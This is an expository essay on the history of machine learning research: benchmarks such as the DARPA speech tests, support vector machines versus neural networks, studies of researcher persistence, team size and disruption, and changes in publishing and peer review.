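Koch and Peterson report that the statistical program won narrowly in 1987, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams entered the next year, and the statistical approach decisively beat the rule-based one.

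Both programs mixed the two approaches. Carnegie Mellon's also used probabilities, and BBN's also had a pronunciation dictionary. But BBN's final report to DARPA, *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), describes an experiment that is hard to explain on the older view. BYBLOS did best with one pronunciation per word, because the trained models already captured the variation that the extra entries were meant to cover. BBN told Carnegie Mellon, whose next system, Sphinx, improved dramatically when it dropped its alternative pronunciations. DARPA had wanted this kind of exchange between competitors, who had to share their methods.

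Fixed test conditions mattered because the scores depended heavily on them. In March 1987, BYBLOS got 97.8% of words right with a grammar that allowed about ten next words on average. With no grammar, so that any of the 1,000 words could come next, it got 65%. A laboratory that chose its own conditions could have reported either figure as its system's accuracy. With an intermediate grammar that allowed about 60 next words, the error fell from about 10% in March 1987 to 7.5% in October, 3.4% in May 1988 and about 3% in February 1989. The speakers changed between tests, so the comparison is not exact, but an official with no knowledge of phonetics could follow it. In the live test of autumn 1987, Sears himself read 30 sentences to BYBLOS, and it got 4.4% of his words wrong.

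The early tests were less strict than they sound. The two laboratories ran them on their own machines with their own scoring software, and both had the full list of sentences from which the Bureau drew the test. David Pallett, who set out the test procedures for the Bureau, acknowledged that the laboratories had in some cases fitted their grammars to this list. The rules also included a warning that repeatedly using the same test sentences was in effect training on them. Researchers almost completely ignored this warning in later benchmarks. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, statisticians wanted test data locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet. The book calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because in theory they should not have worked as well as they did.

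At first many researchers complained that the tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Liberman thinks the approach succeeded because it gave newcomers a clear task and the data to attempt it, and because steady small gains justified steady funding. The approach also persuaded skeptics. Bob Moore, who worked on formal grammars, recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that in 1984 he was sure Jelinek's statistics could not be useful. About five years later he began to meet Jelinek often, partly at DARPA's meetings, and gradually changed his mind.

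In his 2024 essay *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho argues more generally that a field speeds up when its researchers routinely share data, share code and compete on common challenges. A newcomer can then rerun someone else's experiment, change one thing and find out the same day whether the score improves. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility. The speech researchers of 1987 had the data and the challenge but only some of the code. Donoho's account explains well why progress became fast after 2012, but it applies to any method that runs on a computer, so it does not explain why neural networks in particular won.

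### What the 1990s mainstream wanted besides accuracy

Several methods had similar accuracy in the 1990s, so researchers could give weight to other qualities. Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, encouraged authors to evaluate their work in several ways. A popular type of graph plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learned from little data. In Leslie Valiant's theory of 1984, a method learns if it is guaranteed at least a $1-\delta$ chance of an error below $\varepsilon$, and if the examples and computing time it needs do not grow too fast as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ shrink.

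Vladimir Vapnik, who moved from the Soviet Union to Bell Labs in 1990, added simplicity. His statistical learning theory measures how flexible a method is by the largest number of points, $h$, that it can divide into two classes in every possible way. A straight line can do this for three points but never for four, because some arrangement of labels like exclusive-or always defeats it, so $h = 3$. With $n$ training examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\eta$:

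$$\text{error on new examples} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{h\,\big(\ln(2n/h) + 1\big) + \ln(4/\eta)}{n}}.$$

Suppose $h$ is 100 and $\eta$ is 0.05. With 10,000 examples the last term is about 0.25, so the error on new examples is at most about 25 percentage points above the training error. With a million examples the gap is at most about 3 points.

Support vector machines grew out of this theory. Give each example $x_i$ a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1. The method finds the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes, which means solving

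$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

The gap is $2/\lVert w \rVert$ wide, and a wide gap limits the method's flexibility even when each example consists of many numbers. In this kind of problem, any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one, so two people with the same data and settings get the same answer.

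A flat boundary in the original measurements would fail on exclusive-or, as the perceptron did. But if the program also receives the product of the two inputs, a flat boundary is enough, since $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. An image of 256 pixels has 32,896 such products, counting squares. The method doesn't have to list them, because it uses only the similarity between pairs of images. Multiplying two images pixel by pixel, adding up the results and squaring the total gives the same similarity as comparing all the products.

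Neural networks did badly by these standards. Different random starting weights could lead to different trained networks, and getting a good one took a lot of trial and error. Vapnik's guarantee was also useless for them, because a network's $h$ is usually at least about as large as its number of weights. LeCun's digit network of 1989 had 9,760 weights and 7,291 training examples, which makes the last term in the formula 1.37. The guarantee was therefore only that the error rate would be no more than 137%, although in practice the network misread about one test digit in 20.

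This example suggests that the theory was too pessimistic. The bounds were usually too loose to predict the accuracy of support vector machines either. Researchers still had good reason to like support vector machines, which gave the same answer every time and had fewer settings to adjust, especially when datasets were small and computers were slow. But they mistakenly treated the lack of a guarantee for neural networks as evidence that the networks would not improve.

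### Speech recognition changes its mind

Speech recognition, where researchers had worked with benchmarks the longest, may be the clearest case for Koch and Peterson's view. By 2009 the systems that had beaten hand-written rules had become the mainstream. They combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, which describe the measurements expected in each state as a sum of bell curves. Companies and universities had tuned this combination for about two decades.

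In 2009 Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network and kept the hidden Markov model. They tested the system on TIMIT, which came from the same DARPA programme as the 1987 contest and contains short recordings of more than 600 speakers. It got 23.0% of the speech sounds wrong, while the best comparable earlier result was 24.4%. The difference was small, but anyone in the field could judge its significance because people had been publishing TIMIT scores for 20 years.

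Microsoft, IBM and Google then tried the method on much harder tasks, with Hinton's students working at all three companies. In November 2012 the companies and Hinton's own group published their results together in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. The error rates below are the share of words that were wrong, except for Bing, where they are the share of sentences with any mistake.

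| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |

The networks made between 7% and 32% fewer errors than the older method. Google's network replaced a system trained on much more speech. On the telephone conversations, the older method needed about 2,000 hours of speech to reach an error rate of 18.6%, which the network matched with 309 hours. This result was hard to dismiss because speech specialists had chosen the task and the measure long before anyone expected a neural network to do well. Much of this work was finished before AlexNet entered the ImageNet competition.

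### Good scores that changed little

Benchmarks also existed throughout the years when neural networks were losing. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first ones to the late 1950s and their revival to the late 1980s. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for machine learning researchers to share. Researchers also entered neural networks in official contests. ISIP's *BN Recognition Systems*, which summarizes the programs in DARPA's later broadcast news tests, includes a Cambridge system with recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier output back in as input. The only thing that kept neural networks from winning in the 1990s was that they were seldom clearly better than other methods.

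Convolutional networks were slightly better than support vector machines at recognizing handwritten digits, but this did not help them much. In 1998 LeCun and three colleagues compared methods on the MNIST digits. Their best convolutional networks misread 0.7% or 0.8% of the test digits. A standard support vector machine misread 1.1%, and one trained with some extra images misread 0.8%. These scores were close enough that researchers had reason to stay open to both methods, but a good score was not enough to overcome their taste, and many moved to support vector machines for other reasons.

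In computer vision, too, most of the field took little notice of record scores from the Lugano group and LeCun's laboratory just before AlexNet. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gordon Wilson explains why AlexNet had more effect. He says there was a stigma around deep learning, and that it took "striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood" to change minds, which meant winning by a large margin on a task the sceptics cared about.

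Wilson also suggests that without such benchmarks the change might not have happened even now, which seems too strong. Google was putting neural networks into phones by 2012 because they made fewer mistakes for its customers, and other companies would have noticed. Academic vision researchers might have taken several more years to adopt them.

Benchmarks may even have delayed the revival of neural networks. Most datasets of the 1990s and 2000s were small, which suited methods that need few examples. A researcher who followed the scores in 2005 would often have chosen a support vector machine. The scores were accurate for the data of the time, but they didn't show how methods would perform with a hundred times as much. Finding out took someone like Fei-Fei Li, who was willing to build a benchmark much larger than existing methods seemed to need. So benchmarks help explain how the field recognised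 that neural networks had improved, but they explain much less about why the networks improved.

### The dispute over "alchemy"

By 2017 the positions had reversed. That December, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a prize at NIPS for a 2007 paper on training support vector machines and similar methods efficiently. In their acceptance speech they remembered the "rigor police" who had once kept them honest about the mathematics, and compared deep learning to alchemy because often nobody could explain why a trick for training a network worked. Rahimi granted that alchemy had produced useful things, such as better metals and glass, but he wanted systems used in health care to have a firmer basis.

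LeCun was furious. He compared people who keep to methods they can analyse to someone who looks for lost car keys under the street light, knowing they are somewhere else. He also pointed out that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He blamed this insistence on analysable methods for machine learning having abandoned neural networks for years despite good results.

LeCun was right about the history, as the digit scores show. But Rahimi and Recht wanted simple experiments and theorems that would explain the networks, and researchers could keep using networks that worked in the meantime. Recht also co-wrote *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, which puts benchmarks at the centre of deep learning's progress. Koch and Peterson find that many leading researchers now accept Rahimi and Recht's criticism. For example, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, ended a 2020 paper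 on improvements to it by attributing their success to "divine benevolence".

### The narrowing to one method

Koch and Peterson think the field traded variety for progress. They searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms related to five approaches, then estimated how fast papers on each appeared. Papers on neural networks began to appear much faster in 2013. The rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share shrank as the field grew quickly. They call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop.

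Their explanation is that a researcher who needs a top score to publish will usually start from the current best-scoring method and adjust it. Companies have a similar reason to be cautious. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. When scores matter most, abstract theory and ease of explanation count for less, which removes the main reasons to work on other methods. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning also strengthens the reliance on benchmarks, because peers find it hard to judge an opaque network by anything except its score.

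The count shows the narrowing clearly but is weaker evidence about its cause. It starts six years after the first speech contest, so it cannot show what the field looked like before benchmarks. It also shows several methods flourishing from 1993 to 2012, when researchers already competed on benchmarks. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to limited computing power and a stronger interest in theory. If they are right, benchmarks produce a monoculture only when one method gains much more than the others from extra data and computing, and many researchers would probably have switched to that method even without benchmarks. Some of the narrowing may therefore reflect researchers giving up methods that worked less well.

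Kenneth Church helped bring statistical methods into language research in the 1980s, but he shares the worry about incentives. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, warn that chasing top scores crowds out cooperation and work across disciplines. A small group of institutions may also set many of the tasks. According to an AIhub interview about an earlier study by Koch and others, datasets from about 12 institutions account for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

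The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the habit persists, although most of it is argument rather than measurement. *Position* (2026) argues that the field still often judges work by benchmark numbers, even though a different test set or random starting point can change the ranking. *From inference to prediction* (2026) gives some figures for other sciences. It finds that the number of papers using deep learning and AI has grown faster than scientific output as a whole since 2015, while the use of linear and logistic regression has stagnated or declined. This fits Koch and Peterson's prediction that the monoculture would spread beyond AI, but it reveals little about variety within AI, which their count covers only up to 2018.

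Benchmarks may also be providing weaker evidence than they did when they helped neural networks gain acceptance. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that AI developers choose to highlight. Many are presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics, and the paper concludes that they serve marketing more than scientific evaluation. The DARPA contests persuaded sceptics because a government agency set the task and the competitors had to accept it. A company that picks its own tests after training its model can choose the ones that make it look good, much like the laboratory that could report either 65% or 97.8%.

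## What career and citation data say about outsiders and small groups

After AlexNet, machine learning researchers had to decide whether to continue with the methods they knew or move to deep learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) compares how the two choices turned out. It covers 5,359 people who published at NIPS (renamed NeurIPS in 2018) or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and follows their papers at both conferences through 2022. A sample this large is a useful check on the recollections of a few successful pioneers.

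### How the study measures persistence

For each researcher and year, Bao and colleagues measured how similar that year's papers were to all of the researcher's earlier papers at the two conferences. They used a program called SPECTER2, which turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers with similar content get similar lists. Similarity tends to come out too low when one set of papers is much larger than the other, so they drew a random sample from the larger set to match the size of the smaller one, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The resulting persistence score runs from 0 to 100, and the average was about 41.

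The score reflects methods as well as subjects. A researcher who switched from support vector machines to deep networks for handwriting recognition would score lower than one who kept using support vector machines.

Citation impact also runs from 0 to 100. It is the average rank of a researcher's papers that year, by citations, among all papers from the same conference and year. Write $P_{it}$ for the persistence of researcher $i$ in year $t$, and let $\text{after}_t$ be 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The main model is

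$$\text{impact}_{it} = \beta_1 P_{it} + \beta_2\,(P_{it} \times \text{after}_t) + \text{controls} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

The term $\alpha_i$ is the researcher's usual level, $\gamma_t$ covers whatever affected everyone that year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random error. The model compares a researcher's more persistent years with their less persistent ones, so lasting differences in talent do not distort the results. The controls include the researcher's impact the year before and the number, citation record and familiarity of the coauthors.

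### What happened after 2012

Persistence had almost no relationship with impact before 2013 ($\beta_1 = -0.002$), but a negative one from 2013 onward ($\beta_2 = -0.177$). In the later period, a similarity score 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower and about 0.28 more papers a year. Persistent researchers had already published more before 2013.

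The penalty is small for a modest difference in persistence. A paper that would have ranked 50th out of 100 would instead rank about 52nd. The penalty is greater for larger differences. After 2012, years with a persistence score of 70 to 80 had an impact about 7 points lower than years with a score of 30 to 40, but also about 1.8 more papers.

The penalty was near zero until 2015 and then grew unevenly, reaching 2.8 points for every 10 points of similarity in 2022. When each year is compared separately with 2012, the relationship clearly differs only in 2022, so the trend is more convincing than any single year's result. There is no sign that persistent and flexible researchers were diverging before 2013.

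The table divides the years from 2013 to 2022 by persistence score. One researcher publishing in one year counts as one researcher-year.

| Similarity to earlier work | Share of researcher-years | Share of papers | Chance of being in the top tenth for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 12.6% | 6.7% | 14.8% |
| 25–50 | 59.7% | 42.2% | 11.4% |
| 50–75 | 23.8% | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| 75–100 | 3.9% | 15.5% | 0.3% |

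Only one of the 296 most persistent researcher-years reached the top tenth. This is partly because these researchers published about four times as many papers as average, and it is harder to reach the top tenth with eight papers, nearly all of which must do well, than with one. The main model avoids this problem because publishing more papers does not in itself lower their average rank.

Prolific researchers stayed closest to their earlier work. Each extra paper in one year was associated with about 3 points more persistence in the next. People who worked in large teams or with frequent past coauthors also tended to persist more. Bao and colleagues describe previously successful scientists as slower to adapt, but this is mostly true when success is measured by number of papers. Ten percentile points of extra citation impact were associated with only 0.15 points more persistence.

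Prolific researchers may have been sensible to stay put, since they had the most output to lose. Learning a new method takes time, and universities often count papers when they hire and promote. Most researchers fell in between, with scores from 25 to 50, although that group had neither the most papers nor the most citations per person. They may have wanted a balance of papers and citations, or they may have wanted to move further but would have lost too much by doing so.

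### How much weight the result can bear

The data are correlational, because researchers chose how far to move. Those who moved furthest may have had the skills that transferred best to deep learning, in which case others would not have gained as much by copying them. The main model also explains only about 3% of the variation in impact, so persistence was at most a minor influence on how often others cited a paper.

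To deal with some of these problems, Bao and colleagues also split researchers who kept publishing after 2013 into a more persistent and a less persistent half, then paired people across the halves who had been similar before 2013. In the 926 pairs, the more persistent researcher published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). This test is less sensitive than the main model because it gives each person one label for a whole decade. Persistence was linked to more papers in both tests, but to lower impact only in the main model.

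The number of researchers with usable records also fell, from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Part of this fall is due to the study's design, since the sample includes everyone who published in 2012, while later years include only those who came back. The penalty would be slightly larger if the people who left had kept their earlier level of impact, and would disappear if their later work had no impact. The second assumption is extreme, and Bao and colleagues reject it partly because the leavers' earlier papers continued to be cited elsewhere.

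A more ordinary explanation is that persistent researchers were stuck on topics that had gone out of fashion. To check this, Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic in the same year, which reduced the penalty by about a fifth. Fashion could still explain part of the rest, because people who cite papers at a conference full of deep learning may prefer deep learning regardless of its quality.

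### Why the persistent minority is not a counterexample

These results can be consistent with the story of a minority who were right to persist, because the study compares researchers' work with their own past work, not with the direction of the field. Someone who worked on support vector machines in 2005 and still did in 2018 would get a high persistence score, and so would someone who worked on neural networks throughout, but only the first person's method was losing value. The average penalty for persistence mainly reflects people like the first, who were far more common.

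Researchers whose work was already close to deep learning may have had less need to change direction. Bao and colleagues ranked researchers by how similar their work from 2003 to 2012 was to typical deep learning papers, then compared those just above the middle of the ranking with those just below it. Those above it published about 0.16 more papers a year after 2013. They also stayed slightly closer to their own earlier work, by 1.2 points, but this difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.062). The explanation is reasonable, but this evidence for it is weak, and results near the middle of the ranking may not apply to people like Hinton at the far end.

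The Toronto group persisted with neural networks before 2012. The study finds that in those years persistence neither helped nor hurt the average researcher's impact, so a researcher deciding in 2005 whether to stay with neural networks would have learned little from these data about which choice would lead to greater impact.

The study can show who adapted to deep learning but not who originated it. Everyone in the sample had already published at a leading conference, so it includes no complete outsiders for comparison. AlexNet appeared at NIPS in 2012, so its three authors qualify for the sample, but the model treats them like everyone else.

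Only 65 of the 5,359 researchers submitted a paper to the first ICLR, a new deep learning conference, in 2013, but they accounted for about two thirds of the submissions and 77% of the accepted papers. The core of the new field was therefore a tiny minority of machine learning researchers, and most of its work came from people who had already published at machine learning's main conferences.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

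Bao and colleagues suggest that deep learning created openings for lower-status researchers by devaluing what established researchers knew, even though those researchers stayed. Other research has looked at the openings that appear when a leading scientist dies unexpectedly. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active.

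Azoulay and colleagues started with the papers each star scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, a program from the US National Library of Medicine found other articles with similar content, and together these formed a small subfield. This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. The researchers then compared how the number of new papers changed after the death in these subfields and in 31,142 similar ones around stars who were still alive.

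Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers to begin with, so their output fell by fewer papers than everyone else's rose. Total output rose by about 5%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The number of newcomers' papers among the most cited 1% in biomedicine rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited ones barely changed. Much of the growth came from papers that dealt with the central topics of the subfield they were entering but cited nothing from it. In this setting, outsiders brought in ideas from elsewhere instead of working on peripheral topics.

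Few of the stars had sat on the panels that award government grants, so they probably did not keep rivals out by controlling funding. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer newcomers entered the field where the star's former collaborators held positions with influence over grants or journals.

The strongest objection to using this result here is that AI may work differently from biomedicine, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to other sciences. Biomedicine has many small, fairly separate subfields, and one person can dominate a subfield of fewer than a hundred papers much more easily than a whole approach to AI. They also chose to study ordinary scientific progress rather than revolutions. They think established scientists would lose too much by ignoring a real revolution, and earlier studies found little evidence that older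 scientists resist revolutions longer. Their result is therefore more relevant to the lean decades, when a few respected people could discourage work on neural networks, than to the years after 2012.

### Small teams and the disruption index

The best-known claim about small groups comes from a 2017 paper by Wu, Wang and Evans, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, the version Nature published in 2019, covered more than 65 million. A team here means the people listed on a paper, patent or project, not a laboratory or a circle of colleagues.

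They needed a way to tell whether a paper had started something new or extended existing work, and adapted one that Funk and Owen-Smith had designed for patents. Take all the later papers that cite either the paper in question or something in its reference list. Write $N_F$ for the number that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ for the number that cite both, and $N_R$ for the number that cite only the references. The disruption index is

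$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}.$$

A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper but not its predecessors, while a score near −1 means that they almost always cite both. A paper with a low score can still be important. One that Wu and colleagues use as an example reported an experiment that won a Nobel Prize in physics.

By this measure, disruption fell steadily as teams grew. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. About two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for differences in topic. The basic pattern also appears across 48.6 million publications in *SciSciNet*, a public database of scientific papers, though this result uses the same index.

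The main objection is that a longer reference list can lower a paper's score on the index. Suppose 10 later papers cite a paper but not its only reference, 4 cite both, and 6 cite only the reference. The score is (10 − 4)/20 = 0.3. If the paper had also cited a second, well-known reference, which 3 of those 10 papers and 20 papers not yet counted cite, the score would be (7 − 7)/40 = 0, although the discovery and the number of citations are the same. Large teams tend to write longer reference lists, so they would get lower scores even if their work were just as original.

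In 2024 Alexander Petersen and two colleagues controlled for the number of references and citations and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that this analysis had counted only the first five years of citations. They got the same result with a five-year limit, but found that small teams were more disruptive when they counted ten years or more. Their explanation is that papers by small teams often take a decade or longer to get noticed. Wu also co-wrote the original study, which makes independent checks of the reply more useful.

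In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly removed references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those in single-author papers, then recalculated the disruption index. Large teams then scored higher than small ones, whether they counted citations for 2 years, for 30 years or without any limit. This is a strong answer to Lin and colleagues, because counting citations for longer did not restore the small-team advantage.

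Huang and Xie also propose a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. The average rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested both indexes on papers that had won honours such as the Nobel Prize. Given a Nobel-winning paper and an ordinary paper, each picked at random, the new index ranks the winner higher 98% of the time and the old one 73%. In the same test on papers behind the journal Science's breakthroughs of the year, the old index ranks the breakthrough paper higher only 26% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

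The new index may owe some of this success to citation counts. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a paper, 900 of them without citing a particular one of its references, and 200 other papers cite that reference but not the paper. The paper scores (900 − 100)/1,200, or about 0.67. With the same 200 other papers, a paper with 10 citations, 9 of them without the reference, scores (9 − 1)/210, or about 0.04. Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, and so do papers by large teams. Huang and Xie say their result does not show that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

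Their criticism of the old index is more convincing than their claim that large teams are better. It is not yet clear whether small teams are more disruptive, because the answer depends on how one measures disruption. The case for small teams was already weakest in computing. Wu and colleagues found that computing and engineering were the only consistent exceptions to their pattern, and their data left out conference papers, where AI researchers publish much of their most important work. This line of research gives little reason to think that AlexNet benefited from having only three authors.

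### Problem-solvers from other fields

The evidence in favour of people from outside a discipline is somewhat better, though it comes from a narrow setting. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied InnoCentive, a website where companies posted scientific problems and offered prizes, averaging about $30,000, to anyone who could solve them. In most cases the companies' own scientists had already tried and failed. Outside solvers solved 49 of the 166 problems in the study.

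Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions to rate how far each problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each point further from their field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The proposed reason is that specialists in a field tend to use the same methods, so if one of them can't solve a problem, the others may not be able to either. Another author gives the example of a physicist who used electromagnetism to solve what a company had regarded as a chemical engineering problem.

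The estimate is fragile because it is significant only at the 10% level and the survey covered just 39 winners, who rated the distance themselves after winning. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani describe as outsiders in the scientific establishment, were 23.4% more likely to win, but only seven of the surveyed winners were women. Winners also spent far longer on their solutions than non-winners, an average of 112 hours compared with 33, and nearly three quarters of the winners built at least partly on existing solutions.

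The choice of problems is a bigger limitation. Companies had no reason to post problems their own specialists could solve, so the study leaves out most cases in which insiders do better. It supports asking outsiders when insiders are stuck, but it doesn't show that outsiders are generally more creative.

Computer vision in 2012 was a fairly similar case, since the specialists had stalled on ImageNet and the winners of the open competition came from a neural network laboratory. Companies using InnoCentive also judged solutions without knowing who had sent them. An anonymous contest might have suited Werbos, whose job as a civil servant had put off a potential backer. But a contest only helps someone whose solution is ready to test. Neural networks needed decades of work before they could win one, and a prize for a few weeks' effort would not have funded that work.

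## How publishing, credit and openness changed from the 1980s to 2026

In the 1980s, most routes into neural network research depended on knowing people. Authors mailed drafts to colleagues, journals were slow, and some of the best discussion took place at small, invitation-only meetings. In The Transmitter's *The origins of COSYNE*, a neuroscientist whose first conference was the 1988 Snowbird meeting recalls that LeCun, Hinton and Hopfield were there, and that many of the best conversations continued on the chair lifts.

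### Open conferences overtake the journals

NIPS grew out of these small meetings but let anyone attend. Fesenmaier, in *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*, traces the conference to a 1982 workshop where 75 people discussed Hopfield's network. About 600 people came to the first NIPS, in Denver in November 1987.

At the first NIPS conference, in 1987, a biologist or a circuit designer could speak without the approval of an AI department. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, who chose the programme, says in Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)* that the organisers had one liaison to the Society for Neuroscience and another to the American Physical Society. He wanted to reject a fellow organiser's paper, but the general chairman overruled him. He presented his own paper as a poster to convince people that a poster was as good as a talk. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 1987 Venue Overview* lists 90 papers,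 and the titles in ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 1987* range from the visual cortex to electronic circuits. University Hospital Zurich was among the most common affiliations, just behind Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

The other main conference, ICML, began as a workshop at Carnegie Mellon in 1980 and at first dealt mostly with symbolic learning. The two conferences grew more alike as NIPS narrowed. By the mid-1990s, according to The Transmitter, NIPS had turned to pure machine learning and neuroscience was an afterthought, so some neuroscientists started their own meeting in 1996. But in 2001, NIPS still advertised itself to physicists, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists.

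Conferences overtook journals mainly because they were faster. In 1996, Lazzaro sent a mailing list a call for papers with a deadline of 24 May for a meeting in early December (Lazzaro, 1996). A result could therefore reach the whole field in about six months, while a journal could easily take more than a year. Computer scientists also count conference papers as formal publications, as Bao and colleagues point out, so a doctoral student could build a career on them. Newcomers got a quick decision by a known date, but they had to pay for travel. There was also usually only one round of review, so referees could reject a promising paper but had little chance to help its author fix it.

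### The break with *Machine Learning*

In October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, the field's leading journal, resigned together. Jordan (2001) sent out their letter in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. The publisher, Kluwer, charged institutions $1,050 a year and individuals $120, and authors received none of the money. The editors thought this arrangement made sense when papers were hard to circulate, but not once authors could post them online.

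They moved their support to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which Leslie Kaelbling of MIT had founded the year before. It put every article online for free and let authors keep their copyright, while MIT Press sold a printed edition. Hinton and Bengio signed the letter. So did Bernhard Schölkopf and John Shawe-Taylor, two leading researchers on support vector machines, who evidently shared their view of access despite disagreeing about methods.

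Kluwer (2001) replied within two weeks. It promised to post accepted articles for free and to encourage authors to put papers on their own websites, which conceded much of what the editors wanted. It also argued that income from established journals paid for new ones. That was a fair point about publishing in general, but it gave machine learning researchers little reason to pay. According to JMLR's own history, there had been discussions with Kluwer about fees and access before the resignations.

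The change helped readers more than authors. People without a university library could now read the best work in the field, but authors still had to get their papers past referees at JMLR, as at any other journal. Researchers continued to prefer free access. In 2018 thousands of them refused to submit to a new machine learning journal from the publisher of Nature because it would charge readers, according to AI News' *AI researchers boycott science journal* (2018). Tom Dietterich, who had signed the 2001 letter, published a statement condemning the new journal.

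### Preprints and shared code

A preprint is a paper made public before peer review. Physicists started arXiv, the main website for preprints, in 1991, and mathematicians and computer scientists gradually joined (Lemire, 2026, *Research paper overload*). By the mid-2010s deep learning researchers routinely posted their papers there, partly because waiting months for a conference could mean losing credit for a result. An unknown student's paper was now as easy to download as a professor's but harder to notice, since readers who face hundreds of new papers a week tend to look for names they recognise.

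Sharing code probably did more for people without standing in the field. In 2007 Sören Sonnenburg and 15 colleagues complained in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* that few researchers released their programs. One of the colleagues was LeCun, who had once had to write his own simulator. JMLR opened a section for software, and university groups later produced free packages such as Theano and Caffe. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch. Users of these packages wrote only the calculation from input to output and the software worked out the backpropagation, so a student with one graphics card could start within a day.

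The conferences encouraged this. NeurIPS asked authors for code in 2019, and Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that about three quarters of accepted papers came with code that year, up from about half in 2018.

Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared how academics and people in companies share code, using about 9,000 AI papers with linked code. Academics mostly treat code as a means of getting a paper published, while for people in companies it also builds a reputation and can lead to income. Teams that included both groups had more success with their papers and their code, and chose questions closer to those of industry. The comparison cannot show that working with a company causes this success, because companies may pick academics who were already doing well.

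### ICLR puts its reviews online

LeCun, Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2013 for deep learning. Bao and colleagues explain that supporters of an unpopular method often start their own venue because referees at established conferences learned their standards under the old methods and demand more evidence for claims that contradict them. A specialised conference lets results build up until researchers at larger conferences take notice. ICLR needed little of this protection because it opened a few months after AlexNet, and it became one of the three leading machine learning conferences within a few years.

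ICLR's more original feature was open review. Authors posted their submissions publicly, the referees' reports appeared online, and anyone could comment, so readers could see the referees' mistakes. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google submitted a paper to the first ICLR on word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers. The conference turned the paper down for the main programme, but it became one of the most cited in the field. The reviews are still online.

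With open review, students no longer needed an experienced supervisor to learn what referees objected to. Refereeing was still not open to everyone. According to Bao and colleagues, ICLR requires prospective reviewers to have had at least one paper accepted at ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML.

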